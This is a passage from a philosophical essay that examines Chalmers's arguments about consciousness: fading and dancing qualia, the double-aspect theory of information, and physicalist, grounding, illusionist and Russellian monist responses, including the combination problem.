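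Chalmers allows that experience might come in degrees, and he has a separate reason for rejecting the cases in the middle, so the argument does not depend on the trick that "proves" a single grain of sand is a heap. He does not think the argument extends to systems that merely behave like people. A giant table listing a response to every possible input might imitate a person perfectly, but it would contain nothing like that person's judgments, so it could not be mistaken in the way Joe is.

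In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a hostile review of the book, the American philosopher John Searle (1997) objected that the argument begs the question. If specific brain processes cause experience, then a robot without them could have a conscious person's functional organization and still feel nothing, and Searle thought the argument did not rule this out. He had also described the middle of the series differently in a 1992 book, in which the patient knows that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replied that this would need a bizarre law connecting physical states with beliefs. The patient's brain has the same organization as before, so nothing in it could correspond to his new belief that he is going blind, or to his horror.

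Searle also pointed to patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, who can be fully conscious but so paralysed that doctors take them for brain-dead. In *Response to Searle*, Chalmers (1997) replied that his law concerns functionally identical systems, and that these patients function differently from other people. This seems right, but it does not answer the charge that he begs the question. Chalmers finds Joe incredible because rational, conscious beings are generally right about their experiences. But people have observed this only in beings whose brains were made entirely of neurons. Someone who suspects that neurons matter will not be surprised if the rule breaks down as chips replace them.

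### Dancing qualia

Even if the argument from fading qualia works, Robot might see blue where the original person sees red. The people in between would then see intermediate colours, and none of them would be badly wrong about anything. Chalmers has another argument that rules this out, and he thinks it is also the stronger argument against a duplicate with no experience.

Chalmers imagines that he is looking at an apple and experiences red, while his silicon duplicate experiences blue. He places nine intermediate systems between them, with 10 per cent of the brain replaced in the first, 20 per cent in the second, and so on up to 90. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. For simplicity, he takes the system just before this step to be himself and calls the system just after it Bill. The only physical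 difference between them is that Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has neurons.

He now imagines having a copy of Bill's circuit surgically installed in his own head as a backup, with a switch that determines whether the neurons or the chips interact with the rest of his brain. While the neurons are connected, he experiences red. When someone flips the switch, he becomes the same system as Bill in all relevant respects and experiences blue. But the chips do exactly what the neurons did, so the rest of his brain carries on as before, and he doesn't react or lose his train of thought. Someone could flip the switch back and forth while he stared at the apple, and his experience would alternate between red and blue without his noticing.

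Chalmers considers this even less credible than Joe's predicament. He adds that if the material made a difference, our experiences might be dancing now, because the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same job. He sees no point in running the experiment, because he already knows he would report an unchanging red. He would report it whether or not the colours danced, so the experiment could not settle the matter for anyone who doubted the principle.

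Chalmers acknowledges that the argument does not exclude differences in experience too slight to notice, or changes at the edges of vision while attention is elsewhere. It also does not apply to a duplicate that runs at a very different speed, since a surgeon could not swap parts between it and the original. He thinks it would be strange if experience depended on what a system is made of only in cases like these.

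Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) object in *Let's Dance!* that the argument confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the subject CarboBob while the neurons are connected and SiliBob while the chips are, and ask whether SiliBob would experience any change when the switch connects him. He would have to compare the blue he sees now with the red CarboBob saw a moment ago. But on Chalmers's own view, an experience is not a physical thing that a brain could store. SiliBob can only reconstruct the earlier experience, and they argue that he would do so with some of the same visual mechanisms he uses to see. Those mechanisms are now silicon, so he would remember the apple as having been blue all along.

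Van Heuveln and colleagues support this with a variation of the thought experiment in which the switch replaces the whole brain. The silicon brain would be in the same physical state whether or not a carbon brain had come before it. If experience depends on physical state, as Chalmers believes, the carbon brain's experiences can make no difference to what the silicon brain seems to remember. They claim only that the dancing qualia argument does not establish organizational invariance, and take no position on whether the principle is true.

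Their objection explains why nobody would notice the dancing, but some of the implausibility remains. If the same person is there before and after the switch, he now remembers a blue apple when a second ago he saw a red one. Chalmers could say that this is just as hard to believe, since he assumes elsewhere in the book that people's memories of their experiences are not radically wrong. Van Heuveln and colleagues raise, then set aside, the possibility that the switch replaces one subject with another, which would avoid the false memory. That is an awkward claim when only a tenth of the brain has changed, which is why Chalmers keeps the proportion small. The thought experiment makes organizational invariance harder to deny, but how much harder depends on how far one trusts memory in a brain whose material has just changed.

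If the principle is true, a silicon system with the fine-grained organization of a human brain would have the same experiences as that brain's owner. Chalmers concludes that the irreducibility of consciousness does not rule out building a conscious computer. However, the principle does not guarantee that such a system is possible. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with laws of nature that allow only neurons and similar cells to have the required organization.

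### Information

Neither structural coherence nor organizational invariance meets Chalmers's requirements for a fundamental law, because awareness is too vague a concept and the organization of a brain is too complex. Both principles also leave many questions open. For example, organizational invariance implies that an exact functional duplicate of a conscious brain is conscious, but it provides no way to determine whether a fly is conscious.

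Chalmers proposes that a fundamental law could connect experience with information. The law would have to involve something simple and, if organizational invariance is true, something that functional duplicates share. He thinks information meets both conditions. Mass and charge don't, because a brain and its silicon duplicate have different amounts of each, distributed differently. The duplicates do share the organization of the whole brain, but it is not simple enough for a fundamental law.

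He adapts the concept from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948, where information has nothing to do with meaning. What matters is that one state occurs out of a range of possible states. An information space is an abstract set of such states together with the differences between them. The simplest useful one has two states, and there is nothing more to either state than its being different from the other. In a space of *n* separate states, each state carries

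log₂ *n* bits

of information. A physical object realizes an information space through its effects or, in Gregory Bateson's phrase, through differences that make a difference. A light switch can rest at countless angles, but the lamp is either on or off. As far as the lamp is concerned the switch has two states, and its setting carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A thermostat that can turn on the heating, turn on the cooling or do neither has three states, and each carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

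Other spaces are more complicated. A dimmer switch has a continuous range of states, and a compact disc combines a vast number of two-state spaces, one for each location that the player reads. Experiences also form information spaces, through their similarities and differences. The colour a person sees at one point is a state in a three-dimensional space, and her experience of a whole scene combines one such state for every point in the visual field. Her visual system realizes the same space. Chalmers therefore suggests that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. Under this double-aspect principle, whenever an experience realizes an information state, the brain realizes the same state physically. Conversely, experience realizes at least some of the information that physical systems realize.

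Chalmers claims that the double-aspect principle fits the higher-level laws. Functional duplicates have the same pattern of causes and effects, so they realize the same information spaces whatever they are made of. Structural coherence also follows, provided that the information available for controlling behaviour is among the information that has an experiential aspect. But an information state is only a position among other possible states, so the principle, like structural coherence, allows functional duplicates to experience inverted colours. Organizational invariance requires them to experience the same colours. To derive it, Chalmers would need a further law that assigns a particular quality to each information state.

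### Why we judge that we are conscious

Chalmers first came to the idea of information by asking why people say they have mysterious inner qualities. Brains produce such claims and judgments. A zombie's brain would produce them too, so cognitive science should be able to explain them without mentioning experience.

His sketch of an explanation starts in the eye, where three kinds of cone cell respond to overlapping ranges of wavelength. Later processing converts their responses into a position on three colour axes. The parts of the brain that control speech receive this position, but they have no access to the wavelengths that produced it or the firing rates of the neurons involved. If asked how red differs from green, a system in this situation can only answer that they are just different. It would naturally describe the difference as a basic quality that it knows directly and cannot put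 into words.

If this is right, information explains our judgments about experience. Chalmers thinks it would be a strange coincidence if experience itself had an unrelated source, so he looks for its basis in information as well. He recognizes that others will stop at explaining the judgments. The sketch would explain why people believe in indescribable qualities whether or not such qualities exist, so a physicalist may well conclude that nothing else needs explaining. The coincidence is a problem only for someone who already thinks experience is a further fact.

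### The conscious thermostat

Information in this sense is everywhere, including in car engines, rocks that expand and contract, and electrons that change state. If all information has an experiential aspect, experience is everywhere too. Chalmers considers ways of restricting the principle, but he first asks what would follow without restriction, using a thermostat as an almost minimal case. It would have three experiences, one for each of its states. He compares them to all-black, all-white and all-grey fields, but says even these comparisons are far too rich. The thermostat would not think or have any sense of itself.

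Chalmers makes the idea that a thermostat has experience less strange by starting with people and moving to simpler systems. Few would deny that dogs have experience, and mice also perceive the world in some detail. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer distinctions and presumably have simpler experiences. If experience stopped somewhere on this scale while perception continued, it would have to either vanish abruptly or stop corresponding to perception before it disappeared. Chalmers finds it at least as natural to suppose that the simplest processing, such as a thermostat's, comes with the simplest experience. He also points out that the other fundamental properties we know of occur throughout the universe, so it would be odd for experience to appear only late in the universe's history and only in a few complex things. Alternatively, thermostats may have only protophenomenal properties, from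 which experience might arise.

Searle called the idea that everything is conscious the most absurd result in the book. He argued that we know brains cause experience through specific neurobiological structures. Anything else that causes experience must have at least the minimum causal powers that brains need to cause it, just as a diesel engine must be at least as powerful as the petrol engine it replaces to drive a car as fast. He said the thermostat on his wall had too little structure to be a candidate. Thermostats are also not a single type of physical object. Some contain a bimetallic strip, others contain mercury, and a person who watches a thermometer and works the furnace would also serve as one. Searle saw nothing in any of these, apart from the person's brain, that could cause experience.

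Chalmers replied that "causal powers" here means powers to produce consciousness, so Searle's requirement is true but unhelpful. Whether a thermostat has enough structure is the point in dispute. Searle's observation about the variety of thermostats does not settle it either. That variety counts against conscious thermostats only if material matters, and organizational invariance implies that it does not. Chalmers also protested that he was agnostic about panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind or some degree of experience, and that he had explored the view without endorsing it, as Searle mistakenly thought he had. The book supports him on this, since it applies the double-aspect principle to "at least some" information and describes panpsychism as an open question. But the principle still falls well short of a law because it does not determine whether thermostats are conscious.

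Chalmers himself is more troubled by what the unrestricted principle implies about brains. Most of the information in a person's brain never enters her experience. If that information also has an experiential aspect, it must enter the experience of other subjects inside the same head. One can also define many slightly different information spaces in the same brain by following different causal paths or grouping the effects differently. Each might have its own set of experiences, in which case her head would also contain many subjects nearly identical to her.

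To prevent this, Chalmers considers several restrictions. The obvious one is to confine the principle to information that is available for global control, but this is vague, and it applies only once someone has decided what counts as the whole system. Another is to require that the information be amplified, so that small differences have large effects. The degree of amplification might even correspond to the intensity of the experience, but plenty of amplified information does not seem to be conscious. A third is to count only some kinds of causation, which might exclude a thermostat that stays in one state without doing anything. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed later, requires that the system integrate the information. Chalmers does not settle on a restriction. He suspects that there is one, but that simple systems such as thermostats might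 satisfy it.

Chalmers calls the double-aspect principle a template for a theory. To turn it into a law, one would have to specify which information has an experiential aspect and what it takes for a physical system to realize an information space. He also leaves open whether information is merely a convenient way of describing the match between brain and experience or something more basic, perhaps with experience as its inner nature. In a longer reply to Searle, published on his website, Chalmers continued to defend organizational invariance. But he wrote that he was not committed to the double-aspect principle, even in a restricted form, and that he had described it in the book as more likely wrong than right.

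## The physicalist alternative: identities instead of new laws

Chalmers was unsure of his principle about information, but he had no doubt that some fundamental law connects experience with the physical world. Many physicalists answer that experiences are themselves physical states, so there are not two things for a law to connect. If pain is a certain state of the brain, no law links the two, just as no law links water to H₂O. These physicalists can accept every correlation between brain and experience that neuroscientists discover without adding any laws to those of physics.

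### One thing instead of two

Philosophers usually state the identity view as "pain is the firing of C-fibres". C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry signals about injury, and their firing is a placeholder here for whatever state researchers eventually identify with pain. Suppose people feel more intense pain whenever neurons in some region of the cortex fire faster. Chalmers would treat this as a clue to a law relating two quantities, the firing rate and the intensity of the pain. On the identity view, these are the same quantity, which a researcher measures with electrodes and a patient feels.

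Pautz (2020), in *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, illustrates the view with an image from David Lewis. Imagine a grid of black and white pixels, some of which form a smiling face. Arranging the pixels is enough to produce the face, and nobody would look for a law connecting the two. A definition of "face" in terms of pixels would be too long to be practical, because so many arrangements qualify. Someone with poor eyesight might see the face without suspecting that there are pixels. Identity theorists think that experience is related to physics in the same way. On their view, a person can know her pain well without knowing that it is a pattern of neural firing, even if nobody can write out that pattern.

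An octopus can presumably feel pain without a human cortex, so pain is unlikely to be a state unique to human brains. The usual answer is to identify pain with a functional state, such as being in some internal state that is caused by injury and leads to avoidance. Different physical states could play this role in people, octopuses and machines. If all experiences are suitably fine-grained functional states, organizational invariance follows without any special law. A physicalist can therefore accept Chalmers's conclusion about silicon brains and still deny that he found a psychophysical law.

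### The case from simplicity

Dualists and identity theorists have the same evidence, a growing body of correlations between brain states and experiences. Hill and McLaughlin (1999), in *There Are Fewer Things in Reality Than Are Dreamt of in Chalmers's Philosophy*, argue that simplicity should decide between them, since the identity theorist posits fewer kinds of property and no psychophysical laws. J. J. C. Smart had argued much the same in 1959, when he called it "frankly unbelievable" that physics should account for everything except sensations.

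Block and Stalnaker (1999) argue in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* that the dualist's laws explain nothing that the identity leaves unexplained. If they did, the identity's simplicity would count for little. For example, if heat merely accompanied the motion of molecules, we could reasonably ask why and by what mechanism the two go together. Once we accept that heat is the motion of molecules, the question no longer arises. Block and Stalnaker make a similar point about a historian who believes that Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were two men. She might be astonished to find that they lived in the same houses and died on the same day, but once she learns that they were one man, there is no coincidence to explain. She can still ask why he used two names, but the identity itself needs no explanation.

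The British philosopher David Papineau defended the same view of mind and brain in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002). He later challenged his opponents to name a single fact that the identity leaves unexplained, and *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* (Papineau 2010) goes through the candidates. The identity itself could not have been otherwise, so he thinks it needs no explanation. Our reasons for believing it can be ordinary empirical ones, such as finding that pain and C-fibre firing have the same causes and effects. The identity also helps to explain why pain makes people pull away from a flame, since C-fibre firing has this effect and pain is C-fibre firing.

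Chalmers will say that Papineau has left out the fact that C-fibre firing feels like anything. Papineau thinks that anyone who asks why the firing comes with a feeling has not yet accepted the identity, because they are still picturing two things and wondering how one produces the other. This position is consistent, but it works only for someone who already has good reason to believe the identity. The identity of water and H₂O is uncontroversial partly because we can see how molecules that slide past one another make up a liquid, and nobody can yet see anything similar for pain.

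### Why the identity seems contingent

Saul Kripke turned this difference into an objection. He argued that an identity between natural kinds, if true, is true in every possible world. Physicalists therefore have to explain why it seems that C-fibres could fire without pain. This is easy for heat, as Levine explains in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). Someone who thinks she is imagining heat without molecular motion is really imagining something else that produces sensations of warmth and makes mercury expand. Such a thing is possible, but it would not be heat. The same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

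Physicalists usually look for the explanation in our concepts instead, an approach known as the phenomenal concept strategy. Hill and McLaughlin point out that we apply the concept of pain by attending to our own pain, whereas we apply the concept of C-fibre firing through observation and theory. Because we use the two concepts so differently, they will seem to be about different things, whether or not they are. The same difference lets a person imagine pain without C-fibre firing, or the reverse, even if the two are identical.

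Papineau's explanation is more specific. When we think about seeing red, we often have or imagine an experience of red, but when we think about activity in the visual area V4, we do not. The second thought therefore seems to leave the experience out. But a thought can refer to an experience without containing one, just as the word "garlic" refers to garlic without smelling of it. Papineau calls the mistake the "antipathetic fallacy". Pär Sundström objected that we should also make it when we identify the experience of seeing red with "John's most salient current experience", since that phrase contains no redness either. Yet nobody feels that these must be different. Papineau suggests that we may quietly imagine red when we think of John's experience, but he admits that this needs testing.

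He also thinks physicalists themselves have the feeling of contingency. Like Chalmers, he notices how often they say that the brain "gives rise to" or "generates" the mind, but he concludes that we are all intuitive dualists and that the intuition is wrong. He compares it to our sense that the ground is motionless, which astronomy has not removed. He does not think the intuition is evidence for dualism. Dualists who accept causal closure, as Chalmers does, must hold that nonphysical experiences do not cause people to believe in dualism, so people would have the same intuition if dualism were false.

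In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) poses a dilemma for every explanation of this kind. Either we can conceive of zombies that lack the feature of our concepts meant to explain our puzzlement, or we cannot. If we can, then physics does not explain the feature, and we have a new gap in place of the old one. If we cannot, then zombies would have the feature too, so it cannot explain how we come to know about our own experiences, since zombies have none to know about. A physicalist can reply that the first option does little damage to her position. She has already admitted that zombies are conceivable, so she can admit that zombies without this feature are conceivable too. Her explanation does not remove the gap in our understanding, but she never claimed that it would.

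### Deriving water from physics

The identity theorist's case rests on the comparison with water, which Chalmers thinks fails. He had argued in 1996 that we could in principle work out the facts about water from physics. Block and Stalnaker denied this, and Chalmers and Frank Jackson replied in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001). They begin with four bodies of truths. *P* contains all the truths of microphysics, including the laws, and *Q* all the truths about experience. *T* is the clause "that's all", which excludes anything not implied by the rest. *I* specifies who a person is and what time it is for her. Someone who knew all this could derive that water is H₂O roughly as follows.

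1. From *P* she works out where the H₂O is and how it behaves, including that it fills the rivers and expands when it freezes.
2. *Q* adds how this stuff looks and tastes to people.
3. From *T* she learns that no additional substance has the same behaviour and appearance.
4. *I* identifies the rivers in question as the ones in her own surroundings.
5. Her concept of water applies to whatever stuff in her surroundings behaves and appears in this way.
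6. So she concludes that water is H₂O, without making any further observations.

Block and Stalnaker objected that physics does not exclude a second, ghostly kind of heat with the same effects as molecular motion. They said we reject ghost heat because it would be an unnecessary complication, not because our concepts rule it out. Chalmers and Jackson agree that we use simplicity to find out what the world contains. But *T* already excludes ghost heat, so someone given *T* does not need to appeal to simplicity again.

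Another worry is that nobody can define "water" in the language of physics. Chalmers and Jackson reply with a case from the theory of knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most people can tell just by thinking about the case that it isn't knowledge, even though philosophers have failed for decades to agree on a definition of knowledge. So grasping a concept can be enough to apply it to a fully described case without being able to define it.

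Chalmers thinks that no such derivation is possible for pain. It would have to start from *P*, *T* and *I* without *Q*, since *Q* contains the facts in dispute. From these one could work out everything that C-fibres do. But concluding that their firing is pain would require a concept of pain that applies to whatever does those things, and our concept applies instead to a certain feeling. Some physicalists disagree and think that the concept of pain is functional. They reject the first step of the zombie argument, so the rest of this exchange does not concern them.

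Papineau accepts that nobody can derive the identity of pain with C-fibre firing, but he thinks the same is true of many identities that don't seem mysterious. He doubts that "water" has enough descriptive meaning for the derivation above, and he is sure that nobody could derive "today is Tuesday" from physics. Chalmers and Jackson can derive the identity involving "today" with the help of *I*, and they argue that names are no harder. Someone who knew that the man christened Samuel Clemens had published *Huckleberry Finn* as "Mark Twain", and how people came to use both names, could conclude that Clemens was Twain. These examples make it plausible that full information settles familiar identities, but they do not establish that it must settle every true identity, as Chalmers needs.

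### Identities that work like laws

Even so, suppose that pain is C-fibre firing and nobody could ever derive this identity. Chalmers and Jackson argue that the physicalist would then use the identity the way a dualist uses a law. The physicalist's explanation of why Anna feels pain would look like this.

1. Anna's C-fibres are firing.
2. Pain is the firing of C-fibres.
3. So Anna is in pain.

The dualist replaces the second line with "by a law of nature, pain accompanies the firing of C-fibres". In both cases we infer the second line from observed correlations and cannot derive it from anything more basic. Chalmers and Jackson call such a principle "epistemically primitive". They accept that identities need no deeper cause, but argue that an identity can be derivable without one. No mechanism makes water H₂O, yet we can still derive that it is. They suggest that a fundamental law is an objective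 regularity that we cannot derive from anything else and that would still hold under different circumstances. If so, what the physicalist calls an identity is a fundamental law.

This last step is the weakest. Most people assume that a law relates distinct things, and the physicalist claims that pain and C-fibre firing are not distinct. Pautz, who rejects the identity view on other grounds, also thinks that identities add nothing to a theory's complexity, because an account of the world could be complete without them. The earlier step is harder to reject. A physicalist who cannot derive her identities has to learn from observation which brain state is pain and which is the smell of ammonia, as a dualist does. She posits fewer things than the dualist but cannot explain more.

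### Strong necessities

Besides underivable identities, this kind of physicalist needs an unusual kind of necessity, because she says that zombies are impossible although we can coherently conceive of them. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers calls this kind of necessity "strong" and contrasts it with the familiar necessity that water is H₂O. When we seem to conceive of water that is not H₂O, we are conceiving of a possible world whose rivers contain some other substance, and our only mistake is to call that substance water. The physicalist cannot explain zombies as a similar misdescription of a possible world, so she has to say that the world we conceive of is itself impossible.

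Chalmers sees no other examples of strong necessities, and no reason to believe in them except that they would save physicalism. He accepts brute facts about our world, since he thinks fundamental laws are brute facts, but he finds the idea of brute limits on which worlds are possible bizarre. In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, his 1999 reply to Hill, McLaughlin and other critics, he argues that physicalists who use strong necessities to avoid two basic kinds of property would have to accept two basic kinds of possibility, one for what we can coherently conceive and a narrower one for what could really have been the case.

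Strong necessities have some other candidate examples. A theist may believe that God exists in every possible world although pure reason cannot establish it. Kallestrup (2006), in *Physicalism, conceivability and strong necessities*, argues that the assumptions about meaning behind Chalmers's own argument give us reason to believe in strong necessities within microphysics. If he is right, dualists have to accept them too. A physicalist can also admit that experience is a unique case and say that we should expect this because our concepts of experience are unique. Chalmers's demand for other examples challenges her position but does not refute it, because there could be only one case of strong necessity.

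The two sides therefore accept different things without explanation. Chalmers accepts fundamental laws that could have been otherwise, and a kind of property outside physics. The identity theorist accepts neither, but she has to accept identities that nobody could derive from complete physical knowledge, and that a zombie world is impossible even though nobody can detect a contradiction in it. She regards these as limits on what people can work out, not extra features of nature. Whether she is entitled to this view depends on whether conceivability is a reliable guide to possibility, which is where the disagreement over the zombie argument began.

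### Grounding instead of identity

Some philosophers find the identity as hard to believe as Chalmers does but still want to be physicalists. Jonathan Schaffer, an American philosopher, thinks that an experience of red is clearly different from any pattern of neural firing. But he holds that the brain state "grounds" the experience, meaning that it necessarily makes the experience exist. Proponents of grounding mostly explain it by example. One of Schaffer's examples is a piece of cheese with a hole in it. The hole is not a piece of cheese, but it exists because the cheese is perforated, and the perforation guarantees that it exists. Similarly, he thinks that experience is distinct from the brain and that zombies are impossible.

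Pautz agrees with Schaffer that experiences are not brain states and offers his own argument. If you move from a shade of red to one almost exactly like it, and keep taking steps that small, you will never reach a sound. But a series of equally tiny changes could turn the neural pattern for seeing red into the pattern for hearing a trumpet. He concludes that colours have a feature that neural patterns lack, so they cannot be neural patterns. An identity theorist might reply that a change can involve very few neurons and still be large in the respect that matters for experience, but she would then have to say what that respect is.

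Pautz thinks that grounding still requires linking principles. For pain, the best principle a dualist could hope for is that if neurons in a certain region fire at rate *R*, the person feels pain of intensity *f*(*R*), where *f* is some simple function. Chalmers would call this a law of nature. Schaffer needs the same principle with the same function, but would say that the firing grounds the pain. Both also need separate principles for colours and smells. Replacing "determines by a law of nature" with "grounds" throughout the dualist's list does not make it any shorter. Pautz suggests calling the two relations "blinging" and "zinging" to make clearer how little separates the two positions.

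Schaffer holds that whatever is grounded adds nothing to a theory's complexity, so experiences don't make his theory more complex. Pautz replies with a parallel from physics. Suppose there are exactly three laws of motion, and someone proposes that they are really principles of grounding, because the first state of the universe grounds every later state. Her theory would still have three principles, and nobody would find it simpler. Adding that the principles follow from the essences of particles would make no difference.

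Schaffer can also say that grounding is everywhere, so experience is not a special case. The cheese grounds the hole and particles ground mountains, whereas the dualist's laws apply only to experience. Pautz answers that a few very general principles would be enough for holes and mountains. One might be that every physical property grounds some further property. None of these principles is about experience, so none implies that a particular firing rate grounds a sharp pain rather than a dull one or the smell of coffee. The grounding theorist needs additional principles for that, and these apply only to experience.

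This seems right about the number of principles. Schaffer's view, unlike Chalmers's, rules out zombies, but Schaffer must accept more as brute to do so. He accepts the dualist's linking principles and also claims that they hold in every possible world, although he agrees that we can discover them only by observation. These are strong necessities, with no identity to make them less surprising. Pautz concludes that physicalists should accept identity or give up physicalism. He cannot believe the identity himself, and he thinks no evidence will ever decide between dualism and grounding.

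### Illusionism

Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish think that experience in Chalmers's sense does not exist, so there is nothing to identify with physical processes, ground in them or connect to them by laws. On their view, brains process information about the world and about themselves, and this leads people to judge that they have private, indescribable inner qualities. Illusionists try to explain only these judgments. If they succeed, they will have explained everything people say about the hard problem, including what Chalmers says.

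In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers takes this project seriously. He calls it the meta-problem, the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. In a response to the paper, Papineau lists some of the judgments to be explained: that physical processes are not enough to explain consciousness, that consciousness is simple and nonphysical, and that the same brain process could have come with different feelings or none. Chalmers counts the meta-problem as one of the easy problems, at least in principle. His 1996 account of why we describe red as a basic quality was an early attempt to solve it.

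Illusionists argue against experience on the grounds that if an explanation of our belief in it never mentions experience, we should stop trusting the belief, as we would stop trusting a thermometer if we learned that someone had painted on the reading. Chalmers agrees that this is a serious challenge. He concludes that anyone on his own side who proposes a physical basis for experience should be able to say how that basis is related to the mechanism that makes us talk about experience.

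But Chalmers does not accept the illusionist's conclusion. His main reply is that people sometimes feel pain, and since nobody ever would if illusionism were true, illusionism is false. He is more certain that he feels pain than he could be of any premise in an argument that he doesn't. Most people will probably agree with him. An illusionist will say that people do feel pain in one sense, because injuries put them in states that make them wince, complain and want relief. She denies only that there is a further quality of painfulness, and she expects that it will still seem to her that there is.

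Papineau complained that Chalmers had set aside what Papineau saw as the obvious view, that pain is real and physical and the only illusion is our impression that it must be something more. This position is milder than Frankish's, but it leaves the physicalist with the underivable identities that Chalmers and Jackson object to. The full illusionist avoids these identities because on her view there are no experiences to identify with anything. She also needs no fundamental laws or strong necessities, so she has less to accept as brute than anyone else in the dispute. But she has to deny what Chalmers regards as the one thing a theory of consciousness must explain.

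## Russellian monism: experience as the inner nature of matter

Like illusionists, Russellian monists hope to do without psychophysical laws, but they accept that experience is real. They think experience, or some ingredient of it, is the inner nature of matter, so no extra law is needed to connect the two. The view is named after Bertrand Russell, who argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics reveals the structure of matter but not its inner nature.

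### What physicists leave out

Physicists describe mass by its effects: objects with more mass are harder to accelerate and attract one another more strongly. They describe charge in the same way, in terms of attraction and repulsion. These descriptions leave out what it is that has the effects. Russellian monists think that something must fill each of these roles, and that in at least some cases it is either a very simple experience, as panpsychists hold, or a protophenomenal property, as panprotopsychists hold. A protophenomenal property is not an experience but can help to make one up.

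Some philosophers reply that there is nothing to mass beyond what it does. Russell complained that everything would then be "each others' washing", as if a whole village lived by taking in one another's laundry. Chalmers (2013), in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, repeats the complaint but does not regard it as decisive. He claims only that belief in inner natures is coherent and that there is little clear evidence against them. Goff (2024), in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, takes a similar view, and thinks we should decide whether to accept inner natures by asking what they would help to explain. So the case for them depends heavily on whether they help to explain experience.

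### Information from the inside

In 1996 Chalmers came to this view through his idea that some information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. On a cautious reading, the idea is just property dualism. He also explored a bolder reading, which he labelled speculative metaphysics.

Chalmers began with "it from bit", the physicist John Wheeler's slogan for the idea that physical things derive from information. As far as physical theory goes, having a certain mass is just having one of a range of possible values, with certain effects. Edward Fredkin suggested that the universe might be a vast cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells that change state by fixed rules. Creatures inside it could discover the rules, but not what the cells were made of. On the most radical version of the idea, the cells are not made of anything, and the world consists only of differences and the causal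 relations among them.

Chalmers found this picture beautiful but saw two problems with it. First, experiences have a quality of their own, since there is more to red than being different from green. Second, he doubted that there could be a difference that was not a difference *in* something. Two basic physical quantities might both vary along a continuum, and so have the same informational structure, yet obey different laws. He thought some further quality must distinguish them. A defender of pure information could answer that the different laws are enough to distinguish them.

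Chalmers's bolder proposal solves both problems. It holds that the world's basic differences are differences in experience, or in protophenomenal properties, and that physicists describe only the pattern of these differences. He summarized this as "Experience is information from the inside; physics is information from the outside." But he was much more confident of naturalistic dualism than of panpsychism, which he treated as one way the details might work out.

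### Between physicalism and dualism

By 2013 Chalmers was presenting Russellian monism as a serious rival to dualism. He thought it might escape both the zombie argument against physicalism and the main argument against dualism, which is that if every physical event has a physical cause, nonphysical experiences are not needed to cause any of them. If an experience plays the role of mass, it has the effects that physicists attribute to mass.

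Russellian monists have a reply to the zombie argument. When we imagine a zombie, we copy the structure of a person's body and brain but not the inner natures of the particles, because we do not know what they are. Russellian monists can therefore agree that a merely structural duplicate might lack experience. They deny that we can coherently conceive of a duplicate with the same structure and inner natures but no experience. The zombie argument would then refute only the kind of physicalism on which structure fixes everything.

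Russellian monism reverses the usual identity theory. J. J. C. Smart thought that we pick out a sensation by its role and that science discovers which brain process fills that role. On the version of Russellian monism that attracts Chalmers most, we pick out mass by its role, and an experience or protophenomenal property fills that role. Chalmers thinks that whether this counts as physicalism is largely a verbal question.

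His confidence in the view has risen only a little since 1996. In 2013 he divided his credence about equally between Russellian monism and substance dualism, on which subjects of experience are basic entities. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, he gave 30 per cent to panpsychism, 30 per cent to dualism, 10 per cent to illusionism and 30 per cent to something else. He added that the more he thinks about any view, the less he believes it. In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, a survey of views on which the world is fundamentally mental, he writes, "No position on the mind–body problem is plausible," though he takes some comfort in the fact that one of them must be true.

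### The combination problem

The main obstacle is the "combination problem", which William James raised in 1890 and William Seager named in 1995. James imagined twelve people who each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand together, nobody is thinking the whole sentence. Similarly, if every particle in Anna's brain has a simple experience, it is hard to see why those experiences should add up to hers, in which she sees a tomato and hears the fridge humming at the same time.

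Philip Goff, now at Durham University, turned this into a zombie argument in 2009. In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness*, he denies that panpsychists can explain the kind of consciousness we ordinarily take ourselves to have. We seem able to conceive of a world with the same physics as ours and the same experiences in every particle, but where no person or animal experiences anything. If such a world is possible, the particles' experiences do not by themselves determine ours. This is awkward for panpsychists, many of whom gave up physicalism because of the original zombie argument. Goff has since suggested that their gap may be narrower than the physicalist's, because both sides of it involve concepts of experience.

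Even if the experiences did combine, they might not produce anything like human experience. Goff imagines someone who has six experiences at once, including a pain, an itch and a buzzing sound, and whose six corresponding brain states form a circle. She would not experience a circle. Likewise, the arrangement of simple experiences in a brain would not give the person an experience with that arrangement. Another problem is that physicists recognize only a few fundamental properties, so a few basic qualities would have to yield every colour, smell and pain.

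Chalmers suggested in 1996 that simple experiences might combine according to the causal relations between them, rather than their positions in space. The combined experience would have the smooth structure of the information the brain processes. This might deal with the circle, but it does not resolve James's difficulty about who has the combined experience.

Panprotopsychists think particles are not subjects, so they do not have to explain how small subjects combine into a larger one, but they do have to explain how any subject arises from things that experience nothing. Some of them, including Sam Coleman, are "panqualityists", who think matter has qualities like redness even when nobody is aware of them. Chalmers objects that we can conceive of a brain containing any number of these qualities without anyone being aware of them. Coleman explains awareness by its functional role, and so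 faces some of the same difficulties as physicalists.

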